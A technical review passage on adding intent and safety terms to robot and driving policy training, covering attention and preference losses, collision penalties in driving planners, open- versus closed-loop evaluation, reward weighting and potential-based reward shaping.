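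Standard fine-tuning of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 40.5% of trials on four simulated tasks. Rewriting the instructions to name the arm and the object raised this to 42.75%, and adding the attention loss as well raised it to 54.25%. With two extra bottles in the scene, success rose only from 8% to 16%. On a real robot, Wang and colleagues kept the objects in place and changed which arm should take which object. Success rose from 31% to 74%, but this comparison changed the wording and added the loss at the same time, so the simulated results are better evidence for the loss itself.

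The marked region also omits which arm should handle which object, a detail given only in the sentence. When both arms work at once, the region covers both grippers and both objects, so the loss stays the same if the arms swap objects.

Human gaze can supply the target instead. *GazeAct* (2026) adds $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, S)$ to the imitation loss, where $G$ records where the person operating the robot looked and $S$ is the network's attention. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) compared a gaze loss with drawing a predicted gaze point into the camera image. On one task, the success rate was 60% with the loss and 72% with the drawn marker. Removing the marker at test time lowered the second rate to 58% over 50 trials. When the instruction switched between stacking a red bowl and a yellow one, the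 network's attention shifted by 0.117 with the marker, 0.068 with the loss and 0.047 with neither, on a scale where 0 means no change.

These losses score the network's attention, which is only a proxy for intent, because a network can attend to the blue cup while the gripper closes on something else.

### Supervising the quantities that decide success

A request usually implies a tolerance. A person who wants one block on top of another will accept an error of a few millimetres but not several centimetres. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) uses the quantities in a task's success test as training targets. Its system is a planner, not a VLA, and receives a picture of the goal instead of a sentence. It predicts the result of each candidate movement as a compressed internal state and picks the movement whose predicted state is closest to the goal's.

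In a block-stacking task, the success test allowed the hand to be 2 centimetres off, but the hand position recovered from the internal state had a median error of 3.2 centimetres. The state was too blurred to separate successes from failures. Hara and Suzuki's loss makes it keep the relevant quantities. Leaving out the averaging over frames:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{d_k}\left(\left\|W_k z_t - p_t^{(k)}\right\|^2 + \left\|W_k \hat z_t - p_t^{(k)}\right\|^2\right)$$

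The vector $p_t^{(k)}$ is the true value of a quantity from the success test, such as the hand's position, and has $d_k$ dimensions. The matrix $W_k$ estimates $p_t^{(k)}$ from both the current state $z_t$ and the predicted state $\hat z_t$. After training, the engineers discard $W_k$.

Training on the hand position cut the error in hand position to 0.14 centimetres but had a much smaller effect on success. Supervising every quantity in the test raised success by 5.05 points on stacking, from 30.1%, and by about 3.5 points on two other tasks. It made no significant difference on a fourth task, inserting a coffee pod. The loss keeps the information available, but the planner still ranks movements by overall distance in the internal state.

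Supervising only part of the success test can make a robot less successful. In a version with a fixed image encoder, supervising both the hand and the block raised stacking success by 4.2 points, while supervising only the block lowered it by 7.7. Each figure comes from a single training run, with at least 1,000 paired trials.

### Learning from preferred attempts

Some intentions are hard to write as a formula but easy to recognise in a comparison. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, extend direct preference optimisation, the training on better-and-worse pairs that Fan and colleagues used for safety, to whole attempts at a task. For a preferred attempt $\zeta^+$ and a rejected one $\zeta^-$, the loss is:

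$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta^-)}\right)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy after imitation learning, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. At the start, the two policies are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If the new policy becomes twice as likely as the reference to produce the good attempt and half as likely to produce the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22 for $\beta = 1$.

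GRAPE generates the pairs automatically. The policy makes many attempts at each task, a vision-language model divides them into stages, and a language model writes cost functions for the stages. GRAPE then ranks each attempt by its costs, whether it succeeded, and how likely the policy was to produce it. Zhang and colleagues could favour safety or task completion by changing the thresholds in the cost functions.

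| Training | Collisions, real robot | Success, real robot | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| Preferences for safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| Preferences for completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |

Both kinds of preference training outperformed imitation on both measures. Choosing safety over completion lowered the success rate by 4 to 6 points and the collision rate by 9 to 14 points.

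The scoring also affected success with unseen instructions, which in simulation was 47.0% with the full ranking and 36.5% with random pairs of one success and one failure. But preferences teach a robot to choose the correct cup only if the pairs include attempts that choose the wrong one. The engineer would need attempts made under the same instruction, some reaching for the blue cup and some for the red.

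### Penalising drift from the demonstrator

The preference loss comes from an objective that also appears on its own in reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(\zeta)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\zeta)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)\big)$$

The second part penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference policy, which may imitate demonstrators or come from pretraining. This can preserve good habits that nobody wrote into the reward. For the cup robot with no safety term, going straight across the table scores 0.669 and going around scores 0.547. If the reference goes around in 98% of its runs, as careful demonstrators did, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.39 for a policy that always goes straight and 0.002 for one that always goes around. Going around now scores higher, although the objective has no term for the vase.

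The same penalty preserves the reference policy's errors. If the reference reaches for the blue cup 99% of the time regardless of the instruction, a policy that reaches for the red one when asked incurs a penalty of 0.46. A drift penalty is therefore a poor intent term when the reference doesn't follow instructions. Engineers can lower $\beta$ as training goes on to let the policy move away from its reference.

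### Changing the pretraining instead

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the order in which the network learns, without adding a term. Many VLAs join a pretrained vision-language model to an "action expert", a smaller network that generates the movements and whose weights start at random values. APT first trains the action expert on images and movements without instructions, while the vision-language model stays fixed. It then adds the instructions and trains the two parts together.

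Teaching a policy to ignore language first can make sense because the image-only policy is easy to learn anyway, and once the network has learned it, only the instruction can lower the loss much further. Xu and colleagues' 2025 paper makes this argument for a method that freezes the image-only part. APT doesn't freeze it, so the argument applies less strictly. The remaining gain from using the instruction is also no larger than before, since $\varepsilon$ depends on the data.

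A pick-and-place simulation isolates the effect of the extra stage by running the same network with and without it. With the stage, success rose from 88% to 98% with familiar objects, from 56% to 84% with unseen objects, and from 66% to 92% with unseen containers. Ordinary success and instruction following both improved.

The APT paper also compares methods on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the original LIBERO tasks in two ways. It swaps the positions of objects while keeping the instruction, or it keeps the scene and names a different object. These are averages over the benchmark's four parts:

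| Policy | Positions swapped | New object named |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, vision-language model fixed | 20% | 18% |
| APT, vision-language model fine-tuned | 27% | 28% |

LangForce followed new requests much more often than $\pi_{0.5}$ but did worse when objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce's training term makes the policy rely too heavily on language and too little on the layout it sees. That may be right, but the two policies also differ in their underlying models and pretraining data, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the term. Even the best of these policies fails more than 70% of the time.

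### Swapping the target in an unchanged scene

LIBERO-PRO's tests are of a type that became common in late 2026. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) separates changes that leave the memorised movement correct, such as a rephrased instruction, from changes that require a different movement, such as a new target. When a different movement was required, success stayed at least 34 points below success on the ordinary tests. This held whether training used a quarter of the original data or all of it, so more data of the same kind evidently did not close the gap.

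In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene fixed and asked the robot for a different object that was visible and within reach. The table shows which object the robot went for.

| Setting | Policy | Requested object | Old target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
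| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the original instructions, all four policies succeeded on at least 98% of the simulated tasks.

The policies did respond to language. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, and these identified the requested object almost perfectly. This was easy to do, because the classifiers used the network's representation of the instruction itself, but it shows that the network hadn't lost the word for the object. By a measure based on attention, the instruction contributed 26–28% of the input to the movements of $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. Jiang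 and colleagues note that these measurements don't establish a cause.

*InstructMove* (2026) reports somewhat better results for $\pi_{0.5}$. In 100 fixed scenes, the policy could use a valid description to find a new target, but it often grasped something even when the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there. The benchmark's scenes permit several actions. If the policy also trained on such scenes, the bound would lead us to expect the better result.

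In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs and found two shortcuts that may cause such failures. When asked for a new object in a familiar scene, three models went where the scene's original task would have sent them. The other three, all from the $\pi$ family, mostly went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now elsewhere. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that $\pi_{0.5}$ sticks to the scene's old target, perhaps because the two studies used different scenes and requests.

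In $\pi_{0.5}$, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence movement. In 200 trials with moved objects, the unmodified policy reached the right object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, so the policy was using the image. Blocking the direct route from instruction to movement raised it to 64, so that route had been directing the arm to the old position. When nothing had moved, the policy without the direct route still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials, which is why ordinary tests miss the problem.

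An attention loss may not correct this, because $\pi_{0.5}$ already looked at the right object and still reached for the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues change how the trained policy generates movements, without retraining it, by strengthening the influence of the image route and subtracting that of the direct route. On the LIBERO-PRO tests with moved objects, this raised the share of trials in which the arm reached the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%.

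## Adding safety terms to an imitation loss

A policy that moves toward the right object can still hit something on the way. Most of the published work on adding collision terms to an imitation loss is on self-driving cars. A typical driving planner takes camera images and a command such as "turn left", and outputs a path for the next three seconds as six positions, half a second apart. It learns by imitating recorded human driving.

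*VAD* (2023), a planner that many later systems build on, added three safety terms to this objective. They penalise a path for coming too close to other road users, for crossing the edge of the road, and for pointing away from the direction of the lane. In simplified form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\|p_t - p_t^{*}\|_1 + w_1\max(0,\,\delta - d_t) + w_2\max(0,\,\delta_e - e_t) + w_3\,|\phi_t|\Big)$$

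The first term is the imitation error, the distance between the planned position $p_t$ and the human driver's position $p_t^{*}$. In the other terms, $d_t$ is the gap to the nearest road user, $e_t$ is the distance to the road edge, and $\phi_t$ is the angle between the path and the lane. The margins $\delta$ and $\delta_e$ are the clearances the engineer wants.

Suppose $\delta$ is 1 metre and three planned positions leave gaps of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3 metres. The first position is outside the margin and adds 0. The others fall short by 0.2 and 0.7, so the collision term averages 0.3. Moving the third position 10 centimetres further away lowers that average by about 0.033, while moving the first by the same amount has no effect.

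How far a term shifts the path depends on its weight and on the form of the imitation error. Say a human passed a parked car with a gap of 0.8 metres. With the absolute error in the formula, every extra centimetre of clearance adds 1 centimetre to the imitation error and takes $w_1$ centimetres off the collision term. The best gap therefore stays at 0.8 metres if $w_1$ is below 1 and jumps to the full metre if it is above 1. With a squared error, the best gap increases gradually with the weight and is 0.85 metres at a weight of 0.1. A real network has to fit thousands of scenes at once, which makes the threshold at $w_1 = 1$ less sharp.

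Engineers usually set the weights by hand. *PPAD* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a successor to VAD, used weights of 1.0 for collisions, 1.0 for the road edge and 0.5 for lane direction. *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025) added terms for jerky control, weighted 0.1, and collisions, weighted 0.05, to a squared error in steering and speed. These weights were chosen so that the added terms would not overpower the imitation. Changing a weight doesn't always change the driving much. *Urban Driver* (2021) added a penalty on acceleration to an imitation loss, and the penalty's weight had little effect on some of the methods it compared.

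### Experts rarely come close to crashing

The main difficulty is that the collision term is usually zero and then provides no gradient. Careful drivers keep their distance, and a network that copies them well soon does the same.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated a collision loss with a 1-metre margin for the plans of four trained planners on nuScenes, a widely used collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second city drives. The loss was positive for only 7.4–8.1% of the plans. Many of these were presumably ordinary narrow passes, since by most measurements the planners hit something in well under 1% of their plans.

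### Perturbing the demonstrations

An early remedy was to add synthetic examples of the mistakes missing from the demonstrations. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner at Waymo on about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. The planner is not strictly end-to-end, because a separate perception system converts the sensor data into a top-down drawing of the road. When trained by imitation alone, it got stuck behind cars parked on narrow streets or hit them.

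Their collision loss works on the pixels of that drawing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\cdot \text{Obj}(x,y)$$

$B(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the planner's car will cover pixel $(x,y)$, and $\text{Obj}(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the drawing. The road loss has the same form but counts pixels off the road. Bansal and colleagues expected the collision loss to work only early in training, while the network's predictions were still bad enough to include collisions.

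The researchers therefore shifted the middle of some recorded paths by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original route. Training on perturbed camera images instead targets errors in the network's visual input. Some of the new paths hit other cars or left the road, and the researchers kept these so that the safety losses would have something to penalise. They weighted perturbed examples a tenth as much as real ones so that the planner would not learn to swerve.

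In a perturbed example that ends in a collision, the imitation loss rewards copying the path and the collision loss penalises it, so their gradients conflict. Bansal and colleagues tried weakening the imitation loss, either by halving its weight or by switching it off for a random half of the examples. They then tested each version's driving in a simulator, with 20 runs per situation.

| Training | Collisions with a parked car | Recovery after starting off-centre |
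|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | about half | none |
| + perturbed paths | about half | at least half |
| + safety losses | about half | at least half |
| + imitation weight halved | about half | all |
| + imitation switched off at random (instead of halved) | 10% | all |

The safety losses had little visible effect in these two tests until the researchers weakened the imitation loss. Switching off the imitation loss at random worked better than halving it in the parked-car test, but halving it worked better behind a slow-moving car. In two of the slow-car runs, the planner trained with random switching tried to steer around the car and grazed the edge of the road.

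### Training on collisions

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, used text descriptions to generate situations in which another driver causes the danger, which small shifts to a recorded path don't produce. They kept 1,902 scenes in which another vehicle hits the planner's car and at least one available path would have avoided the crash.

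The car at the centre of each collision scene crashes, so there is no good driving to copy, and the training method, SafeFusion, drops the imitation loss. The planner chooses from a fixed list of paths made by clustering 700,000 recorded ones. A simulator scores every path in every scene for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, and the network learns to predict those scores. Ordinary and collision scenes each have their own loss weight, and training draws about ten batches of ordinary scenes for each batch of collision scenes.

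The test was closed-loop, meaning that the planner's output moved the simulated car. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Collision scenes | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and simulator scores | 0.266 | 0.831 |
| Simulator scores only | 0.336 | 0.833 |
| Simulator scores, with collision scenes added | 0.415 | 0.832 |

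Nearly half of the improvement on collision scenes came from dropping the imitation loss, before the planner had trained on any collision data. The rest came from adding that data, which did not measurably worsen ordinary driving when the planner trained on ten ordinary batches per collision batch. With five ordinary batches per collision batch, the score for ordinary driving fell to 0.802 and the score on collision scenes did not improve. Simply merging the two datasets gave a score of 0.346 on collision scenes.

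The 200 test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the test was easier than one with unfamiliar dangers would be. The planner's score also rose from 0.264 to 0.400 on difficult recorded scenes. But Wang and colleagues selected those scenes because the original planner had failed on them, and almost any change to the planner would raise its score on them.

### Finding more danger in ordinary drives

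Other methods keep the recorded drives but penalise more of the possible collisions in them. A driving planner usually predicts several possible futures for each nearby car, with a confidence for each. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier collision losses used only the most likely future. PPAD uses all of them and multiplies each loss by its confidence. Suppose the safety margin is 1 metre, and a car in the next lane will either stay there with probability 0.7, leaving a gap of 1.4 metres, or cut in with probability 0.3, leaving 0.3 metres. The more likely future alone gives a loss of 0. PPAD also counts the cut-in, which falls 0.7 metres short of the margin, so the loss is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ and the planner learns to leave room for the cut-in.

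A ranking loss also uses paths that nobody drove. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, generate 512 paths that the car could physically follow from its current position. The network gives each one a cost between 0 and 100, and training compares these costs with the cost of the human's path:

$$v_i = \max(0,\; C^{*} - C_i + m_i)$$

$C^{*}$ is the cost of the human's path, $C_i$ is the cost of candidate $i$, and $m_i$ is the margin by which $C_i$ should exceed $C^{*}$. This margin grows with the candidate's distance from the human's path, and it rises sharply if the candidate hits something or leaves the road. The loss is the average of the 32 largest margin violations in the scene.

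Suppose the human's path costs 20, and two candidates 30 centimetres to either side of it both cost 25. One is safe and has a required difference of 5, so its violation is 0. The other clips a parked car and has a required difference of 40, so its violation is 35, and training raises its cost. An ordinary imitation loss would treat the two alike. Almost any street scene has possible paths that end in a collision, so this loss provides examples of danger even when the human drove perfectly.

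*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (November 2026) applies a similar idea to a planner that also predicts how the scene will change. The method searches for paths close to the human's that fail a safety check, and adds two objectives that use them as negative examples.

Safety terms may also change which parts of a scene influence the plan. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (2024) trained a planner with learned constraints against colliding, leaving the mapped lane and getting stuck. In the paper's illustrated scenes, the baseline attended to irrelevant parts of the road and crashed, while the planner trained with constraints attended to the relevant vehicles.

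*FocalAD* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for this effect directly. Its planner picks the five neighbours most relevant to its own path, and an added loss gives extra weight to errors in predicting their motion. This loss does not score the planned path, so it is closer to an auxiliary loss than to a safety term.

Finally, a planner can use its predictions after training. SparseDrive (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes six paths for each command, sets the score of any path that it predicts will end in a collision to zero, and takes the path with the highest score. This rescoring is not a training term, and the losses listed in the paper don't include a collision term. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless count SparseDrive among the planners trained with one.

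### Results on recorded drives

Researchers usually test these planners open-loop. The planner proposes a path from recorded images, but the car in the recording follows the human driver's path. The displacement error is the average distance between the planned path and the human's. The collision rate is the share of plans in which the car would overlap another road user. The table lists both for nuScenes, before and after each change.

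| Planner | Change | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPAD | Confidence-weighted collision term added | 0.57 → 0.61 m | 0.35 → 0.18% |
| Reachable-futures planner | Collisions and road edges added to a distance-only ranking loss | 0.72 → 0.71 m | 0.20 → 0.07% |
| FocalAD | Extra loss on five key neighbours | 0.62 → 0.60 m | 0.12 → 0.09% |
| SparseDrive | Rescoring | 0.61 → 0.61 m | 0.12 → 0.08% |
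| SparseDrive | Post-hoc correction instead of rescoring | 0.61 → 0.76 m | 0.12 → 0.30% |

Of the added terms, only PPAD's made the planner copy the human less closely, by 4 centimetres. Another new component had already raised the planner's collision rate from 0.23% to 0.35%, so part of the term's effect was to undo that increase. Training on perturbed paths without the new term lowered the rate almost as far, to 0.19%, and combining the two brought no further reduction. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the version without the new term kept VAD's simpler term.

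For the reachable-futures planner, Abouelazm and colleagues also tried a ranking loss that ignored distance and used only collisions and road edges. The displacement error rose to 0.88 metres and the collision rate was 0.11%, both worse than with the combined loss, although this variant separated safe from unsafe candidates slightly better. Apparently a planner needs to learn from the human's example as well as from safety terms, even if the only goal is to avoid collisions.

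They then ran the planner on 2.6 hours of recorded driving in Germany without retraining it. The ordering held, with a collision rate of 1.71% with distance alone, 1.48% with collisions and road edges alone, and 0.68% with all the terms. But the learned cost was higher for an unsafe candidate than for a safe one only 63% of the time there, compared with 86% on nuScenes, so a lot of what the costs had captured did not transfer.

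The post-hoc correction in the last row comes from UniAD, another planner, and moves the finished path away from predicted obstacles. Sun and colleagues found that it raised UniAD's own collision rate too, from 0.25% to 0.61%. They attribute the larger displacement error to breaking up the end-to-end design. One plausible reason for the extra collisions is that the correction can bend a path into one the network never evaluated, while rescoring chooses among paths the network already rates as reasonable.

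These differences come from very few plans. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes with two annotated moments per second, or about 6,000 plans, so SparseDrive's improvement of 0.04 percentage points is two or three plans. Plans from the same scene also tend to succeed or fail together. The larger changes, such as those for PPAD and the reachable-futures planner, are less likely to be due to chance, but they still amount to about ten plans or fewer.

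The way a collision rate is measured can affect it more than the choice of planner. According to Chen and colleagues, VAD's collision rate is 0.22% under one common way of averaging over the three seconds and 0.42% under another. Sun and colleagues found two flaws in earlier collision checks. The checks divided the road into half-metre squares, which produced false collisions, and they ignored the turning of the planner's own car. Collision rates are therefore comparable only within a study that uses one method throughout.

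### Why open-loop scores are weak evidence

Even a precise open-loop score would be weak evidence of how a planner drives, because the planner's errors never affect where its next plan starts. Suppose a planner always drifts 10 centimetres to the right every half second. Its six planned positions are then off by 10 to 60 centimetres, an average of 35, which is lower than every displacement error in the table. Each new plan on a recorded drive starts from the human's position in the middle of the lane, whereas a car on a real road would start from where it had drifted to and be 2 metres off course after ten seconds.

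In 2018, Bansal and colleagues found that the version of their model trained only by imitation had a smaller displacement error than the full version on 10,000 recorded examples, but drove far worse in the simulator.

A car's recorded speed and direction also predict most of what it will do in the next three seconds. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) trained a small network on only the car's own motion, without camera input. The network matched the best planners of the time on both displacement error and collision rate. It couldn't have learned to avoid other cars, because it had no information about them, so a low open-loop collision rate mostly reflects that the human driver didn't crash.

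*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) halved VAD's speed reading to test how much the model relies on it. The open-loop displacement error rose to 3.05 metres, several times its usual value, and the collision rate was 0.63%. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test, VAD got a driving score of 41.22 with the halved reading. The FocalAD paper lists 42.35 for VAD with the normal reading. Although the two driving scores come from different papers, they suggest that a change can greatly worsen open-loop results while hardly affecting closed-loop driving.

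### Closed-loop results

Neither PPAD's collision term nor the ranking loss of the reachable-futures planner has a closed-loop ablation in its paper. FocalAD has a closed-loop comparison with SparseDrive on Bench2Drive's 220 routes, where its driving score was 45.77 against SparseDrive's 44.54, and it completed 17.30% of the routes against 16.71%, a difference of about one route. The comparison covers the whole planner, and FocalAD also has a new module for selecting key neighbours, so the added loss may account for only part of this small gain.

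Xiong and colleagues tested UniAD, which trains with a collision loss, in a simulator that creates dangerous situations. The camera images come from reconstructions of real streets, and another vehicle blocks the road or approaches from the side or the front. UniAD collided in 63.9% of the runs, even with its post-hoc correction switched on. These situations are far more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so this figure is not comparable with UniAD's open-loop collision rates on nuScenes, which are fractions of a percent. Still, the collision loss and a low open-loop collision rate were not enough for UniAD to avoid most of these crashes.

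The researchers then trained a small second network to predict whether UniAD's collision loss would be positive. Its inputs were UniAD's internal representations, its planned path and its predictions for other road users. The car braked to a standstill when this network predicted a high risk, which reduced the collision rate to 23.7%. UniAD's outputs evidently contained much information about the danger, but its training had not taught it to brake in response.

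## Adding penalties to a reward and setting their weights by hand

Reinforcement learning can directly teach a car to brake, because the policy drives during training and its reward can penalize crashes. The simplest method subtracts a safety penalty with a fixed weight from the task reward.

The weights determine how the best policy trades one term against another. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for every metre of progress and a penalty of 100 for a crash. A manoeuvre that gains one metre and raises the chance of a crash by $p$ changes the expected total by $1 - 100p$, so the best policy makes that manoeuvre whenever $p$ is below 1%. Only the ratio of the weights affects this choice, so doubling the reward for progress has the same effect as halving the penalty.

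A crash usually also ends the episode, so the car loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. With 900 metres to go, the total loss from a crash is 1,000, and the acceptable risk for one extra metre falls to 0.1%. With 20 metres to go, the loss is 120 and the acceptable risk is 0.83%. The best policy therefore takes more risk near the end of the route, which the engineer probably didn't intend. Discounting limits this effect. If the car covers a metre per step and the discount factor is 0.99, all its future progress is worth at most 100, and the total loss from a crash never exceeds about 200.

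If a crash ends the episode, crashing can also earn a higher return than driving on. Suppose the reward subtracts 0.1 per step to encourage speed, and the car is stuck in a jam that will last another 1,500 steps. Without discounting, waiting loses 150. Crashing loses 100 and ends the episode, so it gives the higher return unless the drive after the jam is worth more than 50.

### The prices in published rewards

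*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studies ten in detail. For the nine where this was possible, it estimates the total reward of a drive that succeeds, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway earned more than staying parked. The table shows five of the nine.

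| Reward function | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Successful drive | Distance per crash above which driving beats parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | any distance |
| CIRL, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | any distance |
| Roundabout driving, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | any distance |
| Crossing intersections, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |

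Some hand-set penalties seem to reflect an accidental choice of units more than a judgment about safety. The CARLA reward adds 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that does maximum damage, so the damage penalty itself cancels the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. CIRL adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour to the reward ten times a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h offsets the 100-point penalty for hitting another vehicle in less than 0.2 seconds.

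The last column comes from finding the success probability $p$ at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

For the intersection reward, $p$ is 0.835. A policy that crashes on one crossing in six is therefore about as good as one that never sets off, and on a 20-metre crossing that means one crash every 0.11 kilometres. LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward of the nine. Even so, driving beats parking there at a crash rate 2,000 times what Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (Their paper prints −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which seems to leave out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Their distance of 1.02 km matches the full penalty, which the table uses.)

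These figures are rough. The human estimates cover only crashes reported to the police, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The totals are also undiscounted, while nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. But even with discounting, the CARLA reward favours risky driving. At 60 km/h, with ten steps a second and a typical discount factor of 0.99, a crash loses at most 167 points of future progress, plus 2 for leaving the lane. The policy that maximises this reward would therefore accept a 6% risk of a crash to gain ten metres.

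A practical argument for low penalties is that a policy early in training learns to stand still when the penalty is high. On a 1-kilometre route with a reward of 1 per metre, a policy that crashes halfway in every second run scores higher by parking once the crash penalty exceeds 1,500. For a policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs, the threshold is about 10 million. A penalty that suits a fully trained policy would therefore stop a new one from ever learning to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that engineers can begin with a competent policy, or begin with a small weight and raise it to its true value. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the first approach for a simulated quadrotor, starting its fixed-penalty policies from one that can already follow a path.

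In practice, engineers mostly set these weights by trial and error. For all eight papers whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues, the researchers had adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Weights found this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training that the engineer used. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a manoeuvre with a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone costs 1.2 cents, which an engineer can compare with the cost of fuel or delay. Overlapping terms would still distort the total. A reward that includes both a collision penalty and the repair bill, for example, would count damage to the car twice.

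The review found nobody who had used money this way for driving, and some outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, have no obvious market price. Engineers who keep their existing weights can still use the exercise to spot a collision penalty of 0.02 millimetres before training starts.

### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Many rewards also contain hints about how to do the task, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. Some hints rewarded the car for passing other vehicles, and others penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane or changing lanes. Hints speed up learning, but they can also change what the policy learns. For example, a penalty on lane changes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

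In the classic example, from 1998, designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions. Every step has a penalty of 1, and a step towards the goal also has a bonus of 3. The net reward is therefore 2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever.

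The slides explain a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which identifies the hints that avoid this problem. The engineer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policies with this addition are the same as those for the original reward. In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal. Stepping back now loses the 3 points gained by stepping forward, so a round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did before the hint.

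To see why this works in general, add up the hints over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the hints change the total by $-\Phi(s_0)$. A policy doesn't affect its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any hint not of this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

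A safety penalty works only if it changes the ranking of the robot's options. In the kitchen example, the engineer adds one so that going around the table scores higher than going straight across. Suppose the engineer wrote the vase penalty as a potential of −5 for every state in which the vase is broken. The robot would lose about 5 points when the vase broke. But the final state must have a potential of zero, so the robot would get those points back by the end of the episode, and going straight across would still be best.

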